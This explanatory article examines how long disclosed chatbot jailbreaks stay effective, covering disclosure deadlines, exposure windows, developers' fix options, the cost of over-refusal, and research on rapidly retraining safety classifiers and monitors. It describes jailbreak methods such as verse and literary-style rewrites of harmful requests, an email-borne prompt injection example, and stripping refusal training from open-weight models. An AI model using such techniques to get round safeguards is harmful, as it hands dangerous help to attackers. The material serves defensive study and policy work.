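# How long disclosed chatbot jailbreaks keep working, and why developers' fixes lag

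## What it means to report and to fix a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot give help its developer meant it to refuse. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and pick up dangerous knowledge in the process. The companies therefore try to stop their chatbots from helping someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers, for example. People outside the companies keep finding ways around these barriers. Some post what they find on social media, while others report it privately to the developer and wait for a fix. How long the jailbreak keeps working after that depends on when one starts counting and what one accepts as a fix.

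A jailbreak may work on a single topic or on nearly all of them. Anthropic defines universal jailbreaks as techniques that let users "consistently bypass safety measures across multiple harmful queries". A cross-model jailbreak works on several developers' models. A jailbreak can be universal without being cross-model, and vice versa.

Security writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive in material the system reads. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise an email, and a hidden line in the email tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a software vendor's explainer, places injection in the way an application handles outside data and describes jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own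 safety training. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* defines injection more loosely, as overriding the developer's original instructions. That would include a user typing the hostile line, which IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls direct prompt injection. Blue41, a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, resolves most of the confusion by separating the attacker's goal (a chatbot free of its restrictions) from the method used to reach it. The difference affects how developers can fix each problem. A company can sometimes fix an injection vulnerability by changing the application around the model, for example by removing the assistant's permission to send email, but this does nothing to prevent a jailbreak.

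### The safeguards in the way

A safeguard is any layer meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. Developers also put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Blue41 lists system prompts alongside safety training and content filters, though system prompts work only as far as the model follows them.

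A classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks harmful. It may check the user's message before the chatbot answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Classifiers are attractive for quick fixes because the developer can update them without retraining the chatbot. The drawback is over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing harmless requests. A filter strict enough to catch every question about nerve agents will also block some toxicology students' legitimate questions. Account monitoring works more slowly. Staff or software look for patterns across many conversations and suspend accounts that look abusive. This cannot undo harmful answers an attacker has already received, but it may prevent more.

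An outsider cannot always tell which layer stopped a request, or whether any did. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, now shows a visible notice when a request is blocked, and that Anthropic sometimes hands the request to another model. iXBT also reported that for the first two days after launching its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran hidden restrictions on requests about building advanced language models. The restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic and had nothing to do with weapons, and company spokesman Edwin Arbus later called them a mistake. Still, similar measures could mislead anyone who retests an old jailbreak, because a vague answer might come from a hidden safeguard and a polite refusal might come from a different model than the one being tested.

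### How software security handles a reported flaw

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it once it is fixed or an agreed date has passed. Much of the standard guidance comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that passes vulnerability reports to affected companies and publishes notes on them. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the phases in order as discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment, when the people who run the software install the fix.

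The researcher sends the company a description of the flaw and usually a demonstration. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggests that the company acknowledge the report within two to three business days. This advice appears in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guide also recommends a reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook the report. Staff then triage the report by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. Engineers write a fix, and CISA advises them to let the researcher test it and to search for other examples of the same class of flaw. Meanwhile the researcher observes an embargo, agreeing not to publish for a limited period.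 Everyone publishes at the end, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the company and the reporter do so simultaneously.

A company's published vulnerability disclosure policy states which flaws outsiders may report, how to report them, and what legal protection they have. The protection is usually a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who test the company's systems in good faith. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports that meet its rules. CISA warns companies against blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without disclosing it. AI developers often handle jailbreak reports differently. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two researchers who have reported jailbreaks, complain of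 secrecy agreements with no end date, whereas the older custom was an embargo of a few months.

A flaw that affects several companies needs more care, since an early announcement by one can alert attackers who then target the others. CERT/CC has coordinated such cases since 1988. It checks the report and contacts the companies, though CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* warns that it may turn away a valid report because the flaw is minor or it is short of staff. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre generally shares the details before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including companies whose products are not vulnerable. It also posts the companies' own statements, even where they dispute its assessment. However, CISA points out that embargoes with many participants leak more easily, and Project Zero (2019),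 Google's security research team, declines by default to pass its reports to third parties, partly for that reason. Anyone who reports a jailbreak that works on several companies' models faces the same choice between warning every developer and limiting how many people know.

### Deadlines

Researchers adopted deadlines because embargoes without them lasted too long. For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let the company that owned the software choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under a 90-day limit, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch available to users by July 2025, so it reported that 95.5% were fixed in time. The threat of publication seems to have worked, although the figures come from the team that makes the threat, and a company may well hurry more for Google than for an unknown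 researcher.

Customary embargoes last one to three months and are getting shorter. Project Zero used to add 30 days after a fix so that users could install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, dropped that allowance and announced two further cuts. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a similar change. The stated reason in both is that AI models now help people find flaws, so someone else is likely to find the same flaw during the embargo, and secrecy protects users less than it did. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit the company to a strict timeline.

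| Who reports the flaw | Time before publication |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, patch or no patch; open to negotiation |
| Project Zero, according to Silvanovich | 90 days, patch or no patch; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | For flaws reported from 1 January 2027: 30 days if high or critical in severity, 45 otherwise; 90 days for earlier reports |
| OpenAI | No fixed period; usually waits for the company's consent |

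All of these limits have exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and in ordinary cases a company close to a fix may get 14 extra days on request. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicted that under the shorter limits software maintainers would "burn out and give up". Some companies told Silvanovich that those unable to meet a deadline might stop trying to.

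A disclosure deadline limits how long the reporter stays silent, but it does not oblige the company to fix anything. Anthropic's and OpenAI's timelines cover flaws that the two companies find in other people's software, not reports that outsiders send to them. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can use 45 or 90 days as a guide, but the developer may never have agreed to that deadline.

### One jailbreak, several exposure windows

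The exposure window is the time from a stated starting event until the jailbreak stops working on a deployed model. The starting event has to be stated because the possible choices can be months apart. If, for example, a researcher finds a jailbreak and spends ten days checking it before she tells the developer, the window is ten days longer when measured from her discovery than from her report.

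| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Discovery |
| 10 | Private report |
| 13 | Acknowledgement |
| 40 | First mitigation: the developer blocks the reported wording, but rewordings still work |
| 100 | Publication, 90 days after the report |
| 120 | Last day on which the jailbreak works |

The exposure window is 120 days counted from discovery, 110 from the private report and 20 from publication. The developer could also truthfully say that it acted within 30 days of hearing about the problem.

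Which start date to use depends on what the figure is meant to measure. Counting from the report measures how long the developer knew about the jailbreak before fixing it, while counting from publication measures how long anyone could copy it. Project Zero uses "window of exposure" in this second, narrow sense. Counting from publication assumes that hardly anyone else had the jailbreak beforehand. If attackers rediscover jailbreaks as readily as Silvanovich and Anthropic now expect them to rediscover software flaws, that count leaves out most of the danger. In that case, even counting from discovery starts late, because the model may have been vulnerable since its release.

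Even careful organisations are inconsistent about which date they count from. In its formal policy, CERT/CC counts its 45 days from the initial report, but in its advice to companies that receive a notice, it counts from the first attempt to contact the company. When several companies are involved, they may also get different amounts of notice. Before publishing *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) on 25 April, CERT/CC notified most developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, so most had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

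The end of the window is often the hardest date to determine. Developers run their chatbots on their own servers and can change a safeguard without telling anyone, so an outsider can find the date only by trying the jailbreak again. If it works on day 90 and fails on day 130, the window ended between those two days, unless the failure was a fluke.

### What counts as fixed

In the invented case, the developer's first repair was an exact-prompt fix, which stops only the reported wording. A technique fix also stops rewordings of the same method. The difference matters in practice because anyone who understands why a jailbreak works can usually reword it, yet a developer who tests only the reported prompt will see a refusal with either fix. Project Zero recalls several similar occasions in software when the initial patch was incomplete or introduced a new flaw, which is a good reason to let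 the reporter check the repair.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are optimistic about technique fixes and say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also mention that research by one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. So a developer can properly block one jailbreak technique and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

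Another remedy is to withdraw the vulnerable model, which ends the exposure to every jailbreak on that model, known or unknown, but also takes the model away from honest users. The US government's shutdown of access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 had this effect. Releasing a safer successor does not end the exposure while the old model stays available. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) described a jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.6, by then an older model that people could still use.

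Outsiders will often disagree with a company about whether it has fixed a flaw. Silvanovich calls the question "challenging and somewhat unresolved" for ordinary software, particularly for code that companies neither ship to users nor make public. A chatbot's safeguards are mostly of that kind. Project Zero still tracks whether companies fix the flaws it reports, but this no longer determines when it publishes.

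Fixes for jailbreaks also tend to be partial, so testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests, or of attempts, on which a jailbreak obtains the forbidden help. What counts as help varies by study, so a 5% rate might include any answer that isn't a refusal in one study but only correct, usable instructions in another.

Suppose a repair cuts the success rate per attempt from 80% to 5%. "Mostly fixed" is a fair description for somebody who tries once. For somebody who keeps trying, let *p* be the chance of success on each attempt and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

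1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.05, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The chance passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. Even if only 1% of attempts succeed, the chance over 50 attempts is about 40%.

Independence is a strong assumption. A jailbreak might score 5% because it always works on one request in twenty and never on the rest, in which case repeating a refused request doesn't help. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. If account monitoring leads the developer to suspend the account after ten attempts, the chance of a success falls to about 40%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

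## Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a software bug

An engineer can usually trace a software bug to a specific place in the code. If a program crashes when somebody types a 300-character name into a box meant for 100, the engineer can find the line that reads the name, add a length check and rerun the program with the input that crashed it. The check stops every overlong name, including ones nobody has reported. The engineer can also keep that input as a permanent test to catch any later change that brings the bug back.

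A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Developers train a language model to refuse by giving it thousands of examples, not by writing a rule about nerve agents, for instance. From those examples it learns to recognise other forbidden requests too, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread over billions of numbers, and engineers can't tell from them which wordings will fail to trigger it. Training the model to refuse one wording may or may not make it refuse the next.

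A jailbreak fix is also harder to test. A program either crashes again on the same input or doesn't, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak now works on fewer than 1% of attempts, a developer needs 299 refusals in a row, even if the attempts are independent, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. That result applies only to the wordings the developer tried.

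Developers that run a chatbot on their own servers do have one advantage, because they can change it for everyone at once instead of waiting for customers to install a fix, as software companies must. OpenAI fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, though the attacks that exploited them relied partly on ordinary software bugs.

### Harmful requests in verse

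Wording can strongly affect whether a chatbot answers a harmful request. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request about weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI systems escaping control. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers, using the developers' default safety settings. On average, the models gave harmful answers 62% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

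Twenty poems by people trying to defeat the safeguards is a small sample, so the team's larger experiment is more informative. The team took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a standard safety test by the industry group MLCommons, and had another AI model turn them into verse. The attack success rate was 8% for the original prose and 43% for the verse. The rate rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's.

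Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote. An answer could count as harmful just for going along with the request, so these rates don't measure how often someone would get a working weapon recipe. The researchers had people check a sample of 600 answers and found strong agreement. They acknowledge that automated judges tend to overcount harmful answers, yet they call their figures a likely lower bound, which seems too confident. MLex describes DEXAI, which runs the laboratory with Sapienza University of Rome, as an AI safety evaluation company, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same judges scored both.

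The New York Times gave the number of systems as 31, which matches a follow-up by the same laboratory that didn't use verse. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests from the same safety test in five other literary or scholarly styles and tried them on 31 models. The original requests succeeded about 4% of the time, and the rewritten ones 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had given harmful answers to only 0.6% of the 1,200 requests in verse, but gave them to 25.5% of the requests in the new styles. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since the researchers used a partly different panel of judges in the second study and told them to count doubtful answers as harmful. Still, the model's resistance to verse clearly didn't guarantee that it would resist the other styles.

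Why verse works is still unclear, as DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported. Bisconti and colleagues mention two general weaknesses identified by earlier researchers. Refusal training covers only some ways of phrasing a request, so an unusual phrasing may not trigger a refusal. Models are also trained to be helpful and follow instructions, which can conflict with the training to refuse. But the team could not say whether metre, metaphor or storytelling makes the poems work. Without knowing that, a developer can't easily tell which rewordings a fix for the technique has to cover.

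### What a developer can change

The quickest fix is to block a particular piece of text from the reported jailbreak. An engineer can write this filter in minutes and ship it the same day because the model itself doesn't change. The filter catches only that exact text, so changing a few words may be enough to get past it. Blocking a shorter phrase catches more variants, but it also stops people who quote the phrase for innocent reasons, such as a teacher explaining the jailbreak to a class.

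Editing the system prompt is nearly as fast. The developer can describe the method in general terms, so the edit may stop rewordings that a string filter would miss, if the model recognises them and follows the instruction. But the new instruction goes into every conversation and can change answers to unrelated questions. For example, a warning about dangerous requests disguised as fiction might make the chatbot refuse harmless requests from novelists. The edit also protects only the applications whose system prompt the developer controls, and businesses that build products on a model usually write their own system prompts.

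Updating a classifier takes longer. The developer must collect examples of the jailbreak, reworded versions of it and harmless conversations that look similar, then train the classifier and check what else it blocks. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to help it study jailbreaks, a policy it admits hurts it with customers. A well-trained classifier can stop a whole technique, including wordings nobody has reported.

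The best-documented example is the repair of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on the model. Eighteen days later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the engineering may have taken less than 18 days. But few jailbreak reports put a company under that much pressure to hurry. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own, and the company did not say how many rewordings it had tested. Anthropic also reported that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

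Some of those blocks on harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably innocent, as what it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only the harmless material in that margin. Anthropic says this is what happened with the Amazon technique. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the government's response was out of proportion to the danger, although the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

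Retraining changes the model itself, so the repair works in every application that switches to the new version, whatever system prompt or filters surround it. The New York Times reports that companies spend months building safeguards into a model before release. A short round of extra training would take less time, but the developer still has to test the result widely, because the training can also change behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak. The model may start refusing harmless chemistry questions, write worse code, or become vulnerable again to a jailbreak the developer had already fixed.

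Withdrawing the model is fast and covers every jailbreak on it. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing access. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Those people could still use Anthropic's older models, which had their own jailbreaks.

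A developer can combine these repairs by blocking the reported string on the first day, training a classifier over the following weeks, and including the jailbreak in the training of its next model. How long the jailbreak keeps working then depends on which repair stops reworded versions of it.

### The price of a stricter filter

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the chats that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million chats a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful chats and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would block 95 harmful chats and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

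| | Harmful chats | Harmless chats |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 9,950,000 |

The filter blocks about 526 harmless chats for every harmful one. A user who complains about a block therefore almost certainly meant no harm, and the developer will get many such complaints. For half of all blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 105,000 harmless chats.

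Suppose the developer now makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of harmful chats but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. It stops four more harmful chats a day and about 150,000 more harmless ones. If the filter targets hacking, most of the people it blocks will be programmers and security staff, who may find the chatbot useless for their work even if the average user notices no change.

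Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra blocks prevent. Four extra blocks would easily justify 150,000 interruptions if one of them prevented a chemical attack, but hardly if all four stopped requests for pirated films. Developers can also make wrong blocks less disruptive. When Anthropic passes a blocked Fable 5 request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, a programmer still gets an answer. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was among the models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The fallback makes sense if identifying them was never dangerous, as Anthropic argues, but it would make much less sense for a request that both models should refuse.

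A company may decide that a fix isn't worth its side effects. The Indian Express describes a loophole that let users get Claude to attack computer networks. The security firm LayerX reported it to Anthropic, but it was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped criminals, but also companies testing their own defences. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that a large number of attacks would eventually force AI companies to reconsider.

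Wrongly blocked chats can also add up as a developer fixes more jailbreaks. If each of ten techniques needs its own filter, and each filter blocks a different 0.5% of harmless chats, together they block 5%, or about half a million chats a day. Developers therefore have good reason to wait and combine several fixes into one carefully tested update, but the known jailbreaks keep working in the meantime.

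### Copies that the fix does not reach

Developers often keep older models running after releasing new ones because business customers have built and tested products on the older ones. Six models, for example, appear in both Italian studies, which came out five months apart. To fix a jailbreak in the older models too, developers have to repeat the work, because a classifier that makes few mistakes with one model's answers may make more with another's.

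The same model can also have different safeguards depending on how people reach it. A company's own chatbot may have filters and a system prompt that are absent when a business connects to the model directly, so a jailbreak that fails in the chatbot may still work elsewhere. Bisconti and colleagues tested models through these direct connections and warned that additional filters in real products could reduce the effect of the verse, or even increase it. Distribution through other companies can also cause delays. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, it did so first on its own services, while customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait.

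Jailbreaks are hardest to fix in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and run. A developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old copies, so a jailbreak that works on an old copy will keep working on it indefinitely. Van hamme's *Jailbreaking* points out that people who run such a model themselves also avoid the filters that a commercial provider puts around its own. They can also modify the model to remove its refusal training. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone".

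Fixing a jailbreak on a commercial chatbot still reduces harm when the chatbot is more capable than the open-weight models an attacker could use instead. The case for fixing it is weaker only if an open-weight model can give equally dangerous help.

### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed at all

"Jailbreaks can't be fixed" may mean that nobody knows a complete defence, or that a developer can't soon close a particular jailbreak that someone has reported. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, although as a seller of these models it would presumably prefer to say the opposite. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although it also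 found that the safeguards had improved. There are unlimited ways to phrase a request, so a developer can't test them all.

The second claim is much weaker. Anthropic says it repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies "can usually implement a fix" once they learn of a jailbreak. The verse study offers some independent support for this, because the same requests, rewritten as verse, usually worked against DeepSeek's models but rarely against Anthropic's. Whatever Anthropic did differently, the methods of 2025 were evidently enough to prevent verse jailbreaks from succeeding often.

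Pessimists can reply that "a particular jailbreak" is ambiguous. It could mean one prompt, which a developer can block today with very little benefit, or every unusual style in which someone could write a harmful request, which would mean solving most of the remaining problem. Google takes a similar view, and has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the ground that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this.

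Google's argument gives good reason to expect new jailbreaks, but little reason to leave a reported one unfixed. Some techniques are broader than a single prompt but still specific enough for a classifier to learn, and the one Amazon reported seems to have been one of them. Some of the remaining delay may have little to do with engineering, since a company's reporting rules may exclude jailbreaks or its lawyers may worry about liability.

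How much a fix achieves depends on how hard it is to find the next jailbreak. If an attacker can find a replacement in an afternoon, the fix protects people for only that long. Anthropic therefore aims to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce and to use monitoring to catch the attackers who succeed anyway. Under that strategy, fixing jailbreaks quickly matters a great deal, because once somebody publishes one, others can use it without the work of finding it.

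## Experiments on updating defences after a jailbreak is found

Some researchers now study how fast a developer can respond to each new jailbreak, instead of looking for a safeguard that resists them all. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* because attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of release. The team, which included Anthropic staff, wanted to know how much protection a developer could get from seeing one example of a jailbreak.

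### Turning one example into a thousand

The experiment used six published jailbreak methods and three chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. An input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, read each message before the chatbot did. To repair it, the researchers took these steps:

1. They collected one successful jailbreak from each method.
2. They had another language model write new jailbreaks in the same style for different harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts per method, some of them useless.
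3. They mixed the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
4. They trained the classifier on this mixture.
5. They adjusted the score at which the classifier blocks a message, so that on the training data it refused as often as before.

The team then tried new jailbreaks made with the same six methods, and variants of each method that the classifier had not seen. On average, the repair cut the attack success rate by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) on the original methods and by 93.6% (more than 15) on the variants.

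Most of the benefit came from the second step. When the researchers only repeated the original examples thousands of times, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%. With 1,000 newly written jailbreaks per method, it was about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues also tried four other repairs. One had a language model write text patterns and blocked any message that matched them. With one example per jailbreak method, the patterns cut the original methods' success rate more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the trained classifier on variants of those methods.

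All five repairs made the system refuse more harmless WildChat messages. The trained classifier had the smallest increase, which the researchers call "minimal" but show only on a chart. They acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because its training included other harmless messages from WildChat. The increase could be larger for a hospital or a security company, whose ordinary messages look less like WildChat's.

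The variants were a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose them in advance and no attacker could study the repaired classifier. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a harder test, in which two automated attacks revised their jailbreaks after each failure. The attacks defeated both of the defences that were left unchanged during the experiment. This shows the danger of not updating a safeguard, but it is weak evidence of how well repeated repairs would work.

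*CAITLYN* (2026), an experiment on prompt injection, did include a repair after the attackers had adapted. Attackers who could read a filter's rules rewrote 38 blocked attacks so that they got through. One update caught all 38, but the researchers had given the system those same attacks to learn from, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch new ones. The share of harmless inputs it blocked also rose from 0.4% to 2.0%, which the researchers call minimal, although it is a fivefold increase.

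### How quickly a classifier goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a classifier's performance changes over time if nobody updates it. They needed dated jailbreaks, but privacy rules kept them from using developers' traffic, so they reconstructed ten months of it, from February to December 2023.

Most of their jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site, along with their vote counts on various dates. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half the draws were weighted towards jailbreaks with the most votes, on the assumption that novices copy popular ones, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest. They added about 900 jailbreaks from online forums after checking them by hand, and 19,650 harmless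 messages from WildChat.

The researchers trained a classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Popular old jailbreaks stayed in the pool sampled each day, so the classifier probably missed a larger share of the new ones. The dates are also approximate, because a jailbreak from the website entered the data only on the day its votes peaked, when people may already have been using it for weeks.

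Next, the researchers retrained the classifier every week. They had no new human labels, so the classifier labelled each week's messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and they trained its successor on those labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless messages, the unchanged classifier missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one 0.3%. Paying people to label every message would have given the same result.

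This result is surprising because a classifier that mislabels a jailbreak as harmless will pass that error on to its successor. Piet and colleagues think the method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's classifier could still detect most of the next week's jailbreaks. The method was less reliable with a poor start. When the researchers labelled only the first week by hand, even with a looser limit of 0.3% on wrong blocks, the retrained classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when people labelled everything.

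Self-training did little against new kinds of attack. When the team tried two automated methods absent from the data, the classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers. A separate monitoring tool caught 51% and 79%. It tests whether a suspicious message also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, so it doesn't need earlier examples with similar wording. It also flags about 1% of harmless messages. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add the new jailbreaks to the classifier's training data.

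These figures assume that attackers don't know about the classifier and don't try to get around it. The experiment also leaves out jailbreaks that take several messages, and all its data come from 2023, when chatbots and jailbreaks were simpler.

### A repair cycle on a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides rarer evidence, from a commercial filter. Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers, sells the filter to businesses that run chatbots. Its staff used to repair the filter by hand. Finding a new attack, triaging it, labelling examples and retraining the filter took between a few days and a couple of weeks. The labelling and training alone took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month.

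In April 2026 Sangfor automated most of this work. Staff now spend about two hours confirming a threat and gathering at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training messages in five hours and check them in three, and training takes another six. The cycle takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second round of training. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over after it failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data.

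Half of the 4,000 messages are harmless, and when the repair is for a new jailbreak method, many of these imitate the method's style. They train the filter not to block a message for its style alone. In the test of one role-play method, the repair cut the share of harmless messages wrongly blocked from 67% to 1.7%, and the filter caught slightly more of the harmful ones. A repair can therefore reduce over-refusal if the old safeguard was blocking messages because of superficial features.

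Repairs also lasted from one version of the filter to the next. Ming and colleagues score the filter out of 100, and the score falls when the filter misses an attack or blocks a harmless message. On the first jailbreak method they repaired the filter against, the score rose from 73 to 97 and was still 96 five versions later. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model, and repairs carry over because the training data includes examples kept from every previous repair. It won't release a version automatically if the score on any older threat has fallen by more than five points. The researchers also repeated the sequence of repairs on other base models and report that the method still worked.

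The company set its own pass mark. Only three of the six threats the researchers describe in detail were jailbreak methods, and the other three were harmful subjects the filter had not learned to recognise, such as help with gambling. The filter judges only single messages or exchanges, so nobody knows whether the cycle would be as quick for jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation. But *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes a different self-updating system, also found that detection improved with updates from outside sources and with feedback on the system's own performance.

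Detecting a threat is a separate problem from repairing the defence. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier filter that retrains itself when it detects unusual messages. Two of the six threats looked like ordinary conversation, so AdaptiveGuard did not detect them and never retrained to block them.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse it might otherwise miss. After each answer, Claude briefly assesses whether the conversation seems harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. That error rate is far too high for blocking conversations, but reviewers can start with the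 most urgent. Anthropic says the technique has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods missed and has helped it improve its classifiers. The technique could also supply the examples developers need to fix a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters trained on artificial conversations, which are generated from written rules about what is dangerous. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests. A revised version refused only 0.38% more of them than an unprotected model. Anthropic says that this version used 23.7% more computing power and that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

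The system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the chatbot's answer. In later tests, attackers found two broad ways to exploit the gap this left, since neither classifier saw the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. The company built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It then reduced the computation required by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, a probe does the first screening. It is a simple calculation on the chatbot's own internal activity, so it adds almost no computation.

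The researchers invited people to try to jailbreak each system into answering eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
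| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

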